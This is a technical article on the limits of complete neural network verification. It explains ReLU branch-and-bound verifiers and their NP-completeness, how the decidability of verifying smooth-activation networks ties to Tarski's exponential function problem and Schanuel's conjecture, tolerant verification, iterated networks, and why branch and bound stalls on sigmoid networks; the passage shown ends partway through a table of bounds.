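# Limits of complete verification for neural networks: smooth activations, perturbations beyond norm balls, and large models

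## What a complete verifier does, and why ReLU networks allow one

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. For example, an alteration too small for a person to notice can change the label that an image classifier gives a photograph, and a test set may contain no photograph altered in this way. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) credits the first verification method to Zakrzewski, whose 2001 work covered networks with a single hidden layer. Researchers could verify larger networks only from around 2017, when they began to exploit the structure of ReLU networks.

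A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time and memory, always ends with either a proof that the network satisfies a given condition or an input that violates it. Such programs exist for ReLU networks, and they work when the network is small and each pixel may change only within a small range. They run into trouble when the network contains curved functions, when the input changes are rotations or rewordings, or when the network is as large as those used to classify photographs.

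### The verification problem

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each result. A neuron is the unit that produces one of the layer's outputs. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Its graph has two straight pieces that meet at 0, and nearly everything below depends on this shape.

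Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, state the problem in its usual form. Let C be the set of allowed inputs and f the network. Let s be a function that turns the network's outputs into a single number, positive exactly when the outputs are acceptable. Put the two together as h(x) = s(f(x)). The task is to prove that

h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

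The specification consists of the set C and the output condition. A counterexample is an x in C with h(x) ≤ 0. If the condition holds, its margin is the smallest value of h over C.

Robustness of a classifier fits this form. The network computes a score for each class and the class with the highest score is its answer. Take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly as class c, and let C be the set of all images in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. This set is a norm ball (for this way of measuring distance it is really a box). Now define

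h(x) = the minimum, over all classes i other than c, of f_c(x) − f_i(x).

This number is positive exactly when c still scores higher than every other class, so proving that h stays positive on C proves that no change of that size can alter the answer. Bunel and colleagues reduce more elaborate conditions to the same form by turning "and" into a minimum and "or" into a maximum. Both can be computed with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), so if f is a ReLU network, h is one too.

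A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time and memory. It can easily have one quality without the other. For example, a program that searches for bad inputs by trial and error may be sound because it reports only genuine counterexamples, but it is incomplete because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. An incomplete verifier typically computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum of h. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the true minimum could still be on either side of zero, so the result is inconclusive. Most complete verifiers today are built around an incomplete one, which they run repeatedly on smaller parts of the problem.

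### Bounding a network with straight lines

The minimum of h over C is hard to compute directly, because h can bend in thousands of places. Linear bound propagation instead constructs a linear function of the input that lies below h everywhere on C, since a linear function is easy to minimise over a box.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose it has reached some layer, with outputs y, and has established that

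h(x) ≥ A y + c for every x in C,

where A is a row of coefficients and c is a constant. Suppose also that there are linear bounds on y in terms of v, the outputs of the layer before:

L v + p ≤ y ≤ U v + q.

Where a coefficient in A is positive, the program must substitute the lower bound on y to stay below h. Where the coefficient is negative, it must substitute the upper bound. Write A⁺ for A with its negative entries set to zero, and A⁻ for A with its positive entries set to zero. The substitution gives

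h(x) ≥ (A⁺L + A⁻U) v + (A⁺p + A⁻q + c).

This has the same shape as before, one layer closer to the input. After enough repetitions v is the input x itself, and what remains is h(x) ≥ A₀x + c₀. Over the box of radius ε around x₀, the right-hand side is smallest when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, which gives

A₀x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c₀,

where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If this number is positive, the proof is finished.

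The weighted sums are already linear, so the lower and upper bounds on such a layer are both the layer itself. All the loss of precision comes from the activation functions.

To bound ReLU(z), the program first needs a range [l, u] that contains every value z can take on C. It gets one by running the same procedure with that neuron in place of the output. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the neuron is simply linear on C. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable neuron, whose input can fall on either side of the bend. The tightest straight line above the graph is then the chord between its two ends:

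ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The upper and lower lines together form the neuron's linear relaxation, and the distance between them is the relaxation gap. At z = 0 the gap is −ul/(u − l), or 1/2 for the range [−1, 1]. A program can search for a good slope, and *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does so by gradient descent.

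Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Let

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x on [−1, 1],

with the property h(x) ≥ 0. (Some authors, Xu and colleagues among them, ask for ≥ where others ask for >.) For every x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so h is 0 everywhere and the property holds, with a margin of exactly zero. Linear bounds do not reveal this. The inputs of the two neurons, x and −x, both range over [−1, 1], so both neurons are unstable. The first enters h with a plus sign and takes its lower line, αx. The second enters with a minus sign and takes its chord, (1 − x)/2. Together:

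h(x) ≥ αx − (1 − x)/2 − x = (α − 1/2)x − 1/2.

The best slope is α = 1/2, which gives a lower bound of −1/2. At α = 0 or α = 1 the bound drops to −1. A program that stopped here would have to report "unknown" even though the property is true. The bound is loose because the relaxation treats each neuron separately, although both depend on the same x and no real output combines their worst errors.

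A slower but often tighter alternative keeps both lower lines, 0 and z. Together with the chord, they enclose a triangle. Minimising h under all these constraints is a linear program, which means that h is linear and the constraints are linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems exactly. In the example, this does not improve the bound, because the linear program also returns −1/2, at x = 0.

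### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, a method from combinatorial optimisation that dates from 1960, tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into parts. It keeps a list of subproblems, starting with the original problem, and computes a lower bound for each. It removes any subproblem whose lower bound is positive, then splits the others and bounds their parts. Splitting narrows the ranges, so chords lie closer to the graph and the bounds usually improve. The program also evaluates h at specific inputs, because any x in C with h(x) ≤ 0 settles the question. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) says the search stops when it finds an upper bound below zero for any subproblem or lower bounds above zero for all of them.

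In the example, both neurons switch at x = 0, so that is the place to cut. On [0, 1] the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, and

h(x) = x − 0 − x = 0.

On [−1, 0] the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, and

h(x) = 0 − (−x) − x = 0.

Neither half contains an unstable neuron, so neither needs a relaxation. Both lower bounds are exactly 0, and the proof is complete after one cut.

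A verifier can split the problem in two ways. Input splitting divides the range of an input coordinate, such as one pixel. Neuron splitting picks an unstable neuron and treats the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective when a network has few inputs. It is also simple, since half of a box is another box. But an image has thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one of them changes the bounds very little. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore mostly split neurons, and much research goes into guessing which neuron to split next. The guess affects how long the search takes but not whether the verdict is right.

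### Why the search must end

Neuron splitting also guarantees completeness. After a split, the neuron outputs z in the branch where z ≥ 0 and 0 in the branch where z < 0. It is linear in both branches, so it never needs another split. If N neurons are unstable on C, each path through the search tree therefore has at most N splits, and the tree has at most 2^N leaves.

At each end every neuron is linear, so the whole network is linear there. The inputs that belong to that end are the points of C that satisfy the N assumptions, each of which is a linear inequality in x. If C is a box, minimizing h over these points is a linear program, and its solution is exact. A positive minimum proves the property on that part of C. If the minimum is zero or negative, the point that attains it is a counterexample to the original property, because no relaxation is left and h takes that value there. There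 are finitely many parts, so checking them all determines whether the property holds on C.

The argument requires activation functions made of finitely many straight pieces and an input set defined by linear inequalities. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function that many older networks use, doesn't meet the first requirement because every piece of it is curved, however short. A sigmoid version of the example above would therefore keep a nonzero gap after any number of cuts.

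It is tempting to think that bound propagation alone could handle the ends of the tree, since there is nothing left to relax. Xu and colleagues showed that it cannot, and remarked that earlier work had usually taken completeness for granted. Their counterexample is a network with two identical neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1],

with the property f(x) ≥ 0. The output is always 0. Splitting both neurons produces four cases, and one of them assumes that the first neuron has a negative input while the second has a non-negative one. No x satisfies both assumptions. Plain bound propagation does not check this. It sets the first neuron to 0 and the second to x, obtains f(x) = −x, minimises over the whole interval [−1, 1] and returns −1. There is nothing further to split, so the program is stuck with a bound of −1 for a case that cannot occur.

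Xu and colleagues restore completeness with a linear program that detects such empty cases, and they state their theorem in those terms. But in non-empty cases, the last step must also minimise over only the inputs that satisfy the assumptions. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + 1/10 on the same interval. In the case x ≥ 0, which is not empty, the output is x + 1/10 and its minimum is 1/10. Minimising x + 1/10 over all of [−1, 1] would instead give −9/10. Xu and colleagues' algorithm meets this requirement in practice because it passes the subproblems it cannot otherwise resolve to a linear-programming solver, which discards empty cases and finds exact minima in the others.

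Such solvers are slow and make poor use of graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the assumptions into bound propagation itself. For each assumption, it adds a term to the function that is never positive where the assumption holds, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the original function there. The term is −βx for x ≥ 0 and +βx for x < 0, with any β ≥ 0. The program then searches for the β that gives the highest bound. In the case x ≥ 0 of the last example, β = 1 turns x + 1/10 into x + 1/10 − x = 1/10, the exact minimum. In the impossible case of the two identical neurons, adding x to −x gives 0, and the property follows. If the assumptions contradict each other by a clear distance, the bound can rise without limit, which the program takes as a sign that the case is empty. The paper proves that with the best β and α the method matches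 the linear program, as long as both use the same ranges for the neurons, and that branch and bound with this method is sound and complete. The method is one of the main components of α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier.

Older complete verifiers look different but also rely on the number of on/off combinations being finite. One approach gives every unstable neuron a variable that is 0 for off or 1 for on, and leaves the search to general-purpose integer-programming software. Reluplex, a 2017 verifier, starts from a guess at the values of all neurons. It repairs the linear constraints that the guess violates, then the ReLU constraints, and splits a neuron into its two cases if that neuron has needed too many repairs. In the worst case, it tries every combination of on and off. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several of its contemporaries are special cases of branch and bound,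 which differ in how they compute bounds and choose splits.

### How hard the problem is

The search is guaranteed to end, but it may take a very long time. N unstable neurons allow 2^N possible cases, so even 300 allow more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. A verifier needs good bounds to keep the number it visits manageable. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that one exists.

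Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check, because anyone who holds a counterexample can run the network on it and look at the output. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a proof by translation from 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

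1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The network adds up these values, and the sum reaches the number of clauses only if all of them hold. One difficulty is that network inputs can be fractions. A second gadget, ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) − 1/2, deals with it: this expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else, so requiring it to be 0 forces a true-or-false value. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be a fast solver for 3SAT, and through it for every problem in NP.

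Bollig shows that the complementary problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete. The ReLUs make the problem hard. Without them, only weighted sums remain, and verification becomes a single linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), deciding whether a counterexample exists remains NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and four neurons per layer, provided that they may be deep.

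These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and networks trained on images need not behave like them. Experiments are needed to determine how well verifiers perform on trained networks.

### The yearly competition

Much of the measurement comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances, for example one digit classifier with a hundred images. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses the time limits, which can total at most six hours, so a benchmark of a hundred instances with equal limits allows 3.6 minutes for each. The organisers run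 every program on rented machines of equal cost. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing if it runs out of time, crashes or answers "unknown", and −150 points for a wrong answer. The right answer is usually not known in advance, so when two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check the violation. Each benchmark counts equally towards the final score, however many instances it has. A verifier that would have finished an instance in a week scores zero on it, the same as one that would never have finished, so the rules don't reward completeness in the strict sense.

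## Whether verification of smooth networks is decidable

The proof that the search must end does not carry over from ReLU networks to networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, though a different algorithm might still work. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program answers every instance correctly after finitely many steps. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) asked whether exact verification is decidable for networks with smooth activations. They knew of no algorithm guaranteed to end with the right answer. For one particular set of activations, they proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if a problem in logic from the 1950s has a positive answer.

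### Polynomial activations

The logician Alfred Tarski studied statements about real numbers that use only +, −, ×, <, =, the constants 0 and 1, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "there is a real number x" and "for every real number x". One of them is "there is an x with x × x = 1 + 1", which is true. Tarski found an algorithm that decides every such statement. Verification is therefore decidable for networks whose activation is a polynomial such as z², because "there is an allowed input x with h(x) ≤ 0" is then a statement of this kind. (The weights are fractions, but multiplying through by the denominators removes them.)

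Even for these networks, the only counterexample to a property can be irrational, a difficulty that does not arise with ReLU networks. For example, let h(x) = (x² − 2)² on [0, 2], with the property h(x) > 0. The only counterexample is √2, so a program that tries one fraction after another will never find it. The argument that places ReLU verification in NP requires a counterexample with finitely many digits, so it does not apply here.

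Networks of squares can also multiply, since

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

They can therefore compute any polynomial p. One more square gives h = p², which is positive on C exactly when p has no zero there. Verifying such a network is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution, a problem called the existential theory of the reals. This problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP and lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a result that places a larger class of statements, those of the form "there are x such that for all y", in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes within PSPACE.

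Exponential activations are at least as hard, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the inputs a₁ and a₂ are the logarithms of two positive numbers v₁ and v₂, a single neuron with weights 2 and 1 outputs exp(2a₁ + a₂) = v₁²v₂. One layer of such neurons, followed by a weighted sum, can compute any polynomial in positive variables. Isac and colleagues mention earlier work that reached a similar lower bound for arctan and Gaussian activations.

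### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski also asked whether an algorithm could decide the larger set of statements in which exp may appear alongside + and ×, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Isac and colleagues proved that the answer is yes if and only if exact verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and the rarer NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

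One direction is a matter of rewriting. The sigmoid is σ(z) = exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), so a sigmoid neuron with input b and output f satisfies

(exp(b) + 1) · f = exp(b),

and no other f satisfies this equation for the same b. The other three activations have similar descriptions. Isac and colleagues work through a network with three inputs and the output

y = 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)),

and ask whether y can fall between 1 and 2 when all inputs lie between 0 and 1. The translation lists the range of each input, one condition per neuron and the condition on y, joins them with "and", and puts "there are real numbers such that" in front. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide the resulting statement. (Here the answer is easy to see: if all inputs are 0, y is 2.)

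The other direction starts from a statement about + , × and exp and has to express it as a verification query. The variables of the statement become inputs of a network, the network applies its activations to them, and the specification imposes linear equations and inequalities on inputs and outputs together. Nothing in this setup multiplies two variables, so multiplication has to come from the activations. Isac and colleagues first obtain the logarithm. For x ≥ 1 it is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1 they use the identity

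σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x),

in which the terms ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. A network can't compute σ⁻¹ directly, but the specification can demand that some input a satisfy σ(a) = x, and then a is σ⁻¹(x). Multiplication of positive numbers follows from ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), and a split into cases deals with zero and with negative numbers.

One obstacle remains. Tarski's statements may contain "for every", whereas a search for a counterexample only asks whether something exists. Every formula with exp has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues knew of no method for finding it. They turn instead to a result of the logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie about the function

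e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)).

When statements use this function in place of exp, a program can find their equivalents, and an algorithm that decides the statements would also settle Tarski's original problem. The network can already express y = e(x) as ln(y) = a, where a(1 + x²) = 1.

The theorem says less about everyday networks than its "if and only if" suggests. Hardly anyone trains with NLReLU, and the second half of the proof needs it. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the paper shows that a solution to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable, but not the converse. Sigmoids alone can supply multiplication, at least on a bounded range. Let the specification require σ(c) = 2/3, which forces c = ln 2. If x = σ(a), then

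σ(a + c) = 2x/(1 + x) = 2 − 2/(1 + x),

and this gives the reciprocal of 1 + x. Reciprocals in turn give squares, because 1/w − 1/(w + 1) = 1/(w² + w). Exact verification of plain sigmoid networks therefore already involves solving polynomial equations, with or without NLReLU.

The second half of the proof also allows inputs to be any real numbers, while a robustness specification restricts them to a box. This restriction probably doesn't remove the difficulty, because e(x) applies exp only to numbers between 0 and 1.

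### Schanuel's conjecture

Macintyre and Wilkie gave Tarski's question a conditional answer in 1996: the statements with exp are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the fractions, which means that no weighted sum of them with fractions as weights is zero unless all the weights are. It asserts that among the 2n numbers

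z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ)

at least n are algebraically independent, so that no polynomial equation with integer coefficients connects those n. Applied to 1 and iπ, for instance, it implies that no such equation connects e and π.

Schanuel's conjecture matters for algorithms because it is hard to recognise when an expression built from exponentials equals zero. A program can compute such an expression to any number of digits, and enough digits will reveal a nonzero value. But if the value is zero, no finite number of digits can confirm it, because a later digit might still differ. The program needs a theorem that establishes when such expressions can equal zero, and Schanuel's conjecture, if proved, would be that theorem.

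As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have settled Schanuel's conjecture or Tarski's problem, though AI-assisted proofs have settled many old questions this year. *Iterated Narrow Networks*, a paper from November, still says the decidability of exact smooth verification depends on contested hypotheses. On 8 December the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced solutions to several large problems in number theory. Rzeczpospolita's *Udowodnił hipotezę Riemanna. Teraz ogłasza rozwiązanie kolejnych zagadek matematyki* (2026) lists the abc conjecture, Vojta's conjecture and the decidability of Skolem's problem among them, but not Schanuel's conjecture. By then Alpöge had released only the theorem statements, 41 of them in the proof language Lean, and not the proofs.

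For networks with a single hidden layer, verification doesn't have to wait for Schanuel. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, who had already translated sigmoid networks into statements with exp, proved this case decidable under some conditions. Divide each input by a common denominator d of the first layer's weights, so that the weights become whole numbers r₁, r₂, and so on. With tⱼ = exp(−xⱼ/d), the output of a hidden neuron with bias b is

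1/(1 + exp(−b) · t₁^r₁ · t₂^r₂ ⋯).

The inputs now enter only through the tⱼ, and the exponential remains only in constants. This leaves a statement about fractions of polynomials, which Tarski's algorithm can decide. A second layer would apply exp to these fractions, and the substitution does not remove that exponential.

Ivanov and colleagues require constants such as exp(b) and the endpoints of each tⱼ's range to be rational. They call their assumptions mild, but this one fails for any network stored on a computer with a nonzero bias, because stored biases are fractions and exp of a nonzero fraction is always irrational. The conclusion still holds if all the biases and input limits are fractions. The constants are then all powers of exp(1/D) for some whole number D, and Tarski's algorithm reduces the question to finding the signs of polynomials with integer coefficients at exp(1/D). Charles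 Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, and the same follows for exp(1/D). Each nonzero polynomial therefore has a nonzero value there, and approximating that value closely enough always determines its sign. This argument works for one layer, and Schanuel's conjecture would provide the same guarantee for many layers.

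### GELU and sine

The first half of Isac and colleagues' proof works for any activation with a formula in arithmetic and exp, such as swish, z · σ(z), or softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)). GELU, a common choice in language models, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This probability is an integral with no elementary formula, so a solution to Tarski's problem would not automatically cover GELU. Many programs replace GELU with an approximation based on tanh, which the translation does cover once the constants are fractions. The verdict then applies to the approximation, which may well be the function that the computer runs.

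Sine seems at first more likely to make verification undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that statements about the real numbers become undecidable once they may use sin and exp together with the constants π and ln 2. The difficulty arises because sine repeats, so sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number. Combined with multiplication, this condition can express whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can answer that question for every equation.

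This undecidability proof needs infinitely many whole numbers. If a network's inputs lie in a box, each sine neuron's input stays in some interval [l, u], where sine completes only finitely many waves. The equation sin(πx) = 0 then has finitely many solutions, all whole numbers, and a program could try them all. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the robustness of a sine network around an image. This doesn't prove that the problem is decidable, because testing for exact zeros is as much of a problem for sine as for exp.

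### Allowing a tolerance

All these difficulties concern cases where the output touches the boundary exactly. A verifier that may give either answer in close cases avoids them. *Iterated Narrow Networks* defines the relaxed problem, under the name δ-robust verification, for a set of bad outputs and a tolerance δ > 0. For a single output h that should stay positive, the program must answer

- "violated" if h(x) ≤ δ for some x in C,
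- "holds" if h(x) > 2δ for every x in C.

If the smallest value of h lies between δ and 2δ, either answer is acceptable. Computer scientists call this a promise problem, because the program only has to be right on inputs promised to meet one of the two conditions.

Tolerant verification is decidable for every activation discussed so far, and the proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. Suppose that changing the input by a distance r changes h by at most Kr. An algorithm can then cover C with a grid in which every point of C is within δ/(4K) of a grid point in C, compute h at each grid point with an error below δ/8, and answer "violated" if some result is at most 3δ/2. If h(x) ≤ δ somewhere, a neighbouring grid point gives a result of at most 11δ/8. If h stays above 2δ, every result exceeds 15δ/8. This algorithm is impractical for images, because a grid with ten values for each of the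 784 pixels in a small picture of a digit has 10⁷⁸⁴ points.

A verdict of "holds" proves the property with a margin greater than δ. A verdict of "violated" proves only that h is at most 2δ at some input, so it can be a false alarm when the property holds by a small margin. If the verifier also returns that input, evaluating h there more precisely can often show whether the violation is real. A tolerant verifier can never prove a property that holds with a margin of zero, such as h(x) ≥ 0 for a network whose output is always 0.

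A suitable δ depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all class scores by 1000 leaves every classification unchanged but makes each margin 1000 times larger, so a tolerance of 0.01 can be strict for one network and lax for another that classifies every input the same way. In practice, a positive margin also limits how finely a branch-and-bound program must split the problem.

Ivanov and colleagues made a related argument in 2018. Because the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), they can turn a sigmoid network into a hybrid system, which combines differential equations with discrete switches. Earlier work had shown that determining which states such a system can reach is δ-decidable if its functions can be computed to any desired precision. They call a problem δ-decidable if it becomes decidable once all constraints are relaxed by δ. This relaxation is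 looser than a tolerance on the output alone, because if the equations for individual neurons may also be slightly off, an error in an early layer can grow through the later ones.

### How hard tolerant verification is

Allowing a tolerance makes smooth verification decidable, but it remains hard. Isac and colleagues report an earlier result that computing the range of a network's output up to a fixed error is NP-complete for any activation whose slope is bounded. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that tolerant verification remains NP-complete for networks with only six neurons per layer. The theorem applies to activations that are continuous, not polynomial, quick to compute and bounded in slope, with a derivative that is non-zero at some point and continuous around it. Sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish, softplus, arctan and sine all qualify. The theorem does not cover softmax or the attention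 layers of language models, because they do not apply a function to one number at a time.

The proof that the problem is in NP relies on the tolerance. A counterexample may have infinitely many digits, as √2 did, but with the tolerance a nearby fraction is good enough. A checker evaluates the network at this fraction with an error of at most δ/4 and accepts if the result is at most 3δ/2. Rounding errors can grow by some factor L in each layer, and so by L^T over T layers. The number of extra digits the checker needs is therefore proportional to T, so the check still runs in polynomial time.

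The hardness proof converts a narrow ReLU network into a smooth one. The ReLU network stores four numbers and changes one of them at each layer. In the smooth network, four neurons pass these numbers along, which is possible because a smooth function ρ is nearly linear close to a point a. For small t, ρ(a + tx) is approximately ρ(a) + tρ′(a)x, so subtracting ρ(a) and dividing by tρ′(a) approximately recovers x. Two more neurons approximate the ReLU, which brings the network's width to six neurons.

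The approximation errors total less than δ/4, so an output within δ of the bad set stays within 5δ/4 of it, and an output more than 2δ away stays more than 7δ/4 away. The smooth network still separates the two cases, with a new tolerance of δ/4. Tolerant verification of smooth networks is therefore in the same complexity class as the exact search for counterexamples in ReLU networks.

### Running a network repeatedly

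Verification can also be undecidable for piecewise-linear networks if they run in a loop. The standard example is a controller that reads a machine's state, acts, and reads the new state. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a ReLU network N with four inputs, four outputs and four neurons per layer, whose output becomes its next input. The question is whether some starting point in a box ever leads into a given target region.

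The paper shows that such a network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The network stores a tape of zeros and ones as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The tape "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Base 2 would not do, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and because the first digit jumps as the number crosses 1/2. A ReLU network has no jumps. In the base-4 code, a number that begins with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2 and a number that begins with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1, so the network has a gap in which to switch. For example,

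ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. At x = 13/16 it gives 1, the first symbol. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the digit 3 then leaves 1/4, which is the code for the rest of the tape.

However, most points in a box are not valid codes, and a point inside the gap could make the imitation reach the target by mistake. A continuous function cannot fix this by mapping every point of the box to a valid code, because it would have to map them all to the same one. The network therefore uses its fourth number to flag invalid digits. This number starts at 0, rises as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and never falls again. The target region requires it to be 0.

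The difficulty then depends on the limit on the loop's steps. If the limit is written in unary, so that a limit of a thousand takes a thousand symbols, the problem is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, a short number can allow exponentially many steps, and the problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose positive answers can be checked in exponential time. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, because an algorithm for it could decide whether any given program halts.

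Allowing a tolerance does not make the problem decidable, because even approximating the worst output over all steps to within an error below 1/4 is undecidable when the number of steps has no limit. The construction relies on stretching distances, since each shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4. *Iterated Narrow Networks* conjectures, but does not prove, that the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases do not arise for loops that never increase the distance between two points.

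## Why branch and bound may never finish on smooth activations

Practical verifiers for smooth networks run branch and bound rather than testing a grid of points. The method is the same as for ReLU networks, but with different linear bounds on the activation. Bunel and colleagues noted that branch and bound isn't limited to piecewise-linear networks, because it only needs a way to bound the output. They considered it "readily usable for complete verification" once someone supplies bounds for sigmoid or tanh. That is true for a property with a positive margin. If the margin is zero, the search may never finish, and if it is small, the search may exceed any realistic time limit.

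### What a split does to a curve

Splitting a ReLU's input range at 0 removes its relaxation gap because the function is linear on each side. A sigmoid is curved on every interval, so splitting its input range can only shrink the gap.

How fast it shrinks follows from a short calculation. Let g be the activation, [l, u] the range of its input, w = u − l the width of that range, and M the largest absolute value of the second derivative g″ on it. Let c be the chord between the two ends of the curve. Pick a point z between l and u, and choose the number k so that

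e(t) = g(t) − c(t) − k(t − l)(t − u)

is 0 at t = z. It is also 0 at l and u, where the curve meets the chord. A smooth function with three zeros has a second derivative that is zero somewhere between them. Since c is straight, e″(t) = g″(t) − 2k, so g″(ξ) = 2k at some point ξ, and therefore

g(z) − c(z) = ½ g″(ξ)(z − l)(z − u).

The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4. Hence

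|g(z) − c(z)| ≤ M w²/8.

If the curve is convex or concave on the range, the relaxation can use the chord as one line and the parallel tangent as the other, with a gap of at most M w²/8. Otherwise, shifting the chord up and down by M w²/8 gives two valid lines with a gap of M w²/4. In both cases, halving the range divides the bound on the gap by four.

For the sigmoid, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). The largest absolute value of σ″ is M = 1/(6√3), about 0.096, so the chord is off by at most 0.012 on a range of width 1. Other activations curve more sharply, with M about 0.77 for tanh, 0.80 for GELU and 1 for sine.

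A verifier that splits inputs gains precision faster on a sigmoid than on a ReLU, because it never cuts exactly at the ReLU's bend. If the bend lies inside a range of width w, the gap can be w/4, and halving the range only halves the gap. The ReLU has the advantage when the verifier splits neurons, because it can then cut at the bend.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, compared ReLU and tanh in recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and feed their own state back in. For each sequence, they raised the allowed perturbation until linear bounds alone failed, then tried to complete the proof with at most 31 splits. On pen strokes of 40 steps, splitting completed 17 of 50 proofs for a ReLU network with 32 hidden neurons, but only 2 of 50 for a tanh network of the same size. With 16 hidden neurons, it completed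 22 for tanh and 13 for ReLU. Lin and Hong's explanation is that tightening a few curves can be enough in a narrow network, whereas a wide one benefits more from making neurons exact. The networks were trained separately, so differences in their margins may also have affected the results. Splitting consistently took longer for tanh, because the program has to compute new bounding lines in every branch.

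### A true property that the search never proves

The ReLU example from the first section has a sigmoid counterpart. Let

h(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1 on [−1, 1],

with the property h(x) ≥ 0. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), h is 0 everywhere, and the property holds with a margin of zero.

The inputs of both neurons range over [−1, 1], and both neurons enter h with a plus sign, so the program needs a lower line for each. The best choice is the line that passes through the right end of the curve and touches it near z = −0.49, which is about 0.4954 + 0.2357z. When the program adds the two lines, the terms in x cancel and leave

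h(x) ≥ 2 × 0.4954 − 1 ≈ −0.0092.

The program then splits the interval at x = 0. On [0, 1], σ(x) bends downwards, so its best linear lower bound is the chord, 0.5 + 0.2311x. The other neuron's input, −x, lies in [−1, 0], where the sigmoid bends upwards and its tangents lie below it. If the program picks the tangent with the same slope as the chord, the terms in x cancel again, leaving a lower bound of about −0.0071, which is minus the largest distance between the sigmoid and its chord. On [−1, 0] the neurons swap roles and the bound is the same.

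Further halving repeats this calculation on shorter arcs:

| Width of each piece | Number of pieces | Worst lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.0092 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.0071 |
| 1/2 | 4 | −0.0024 |
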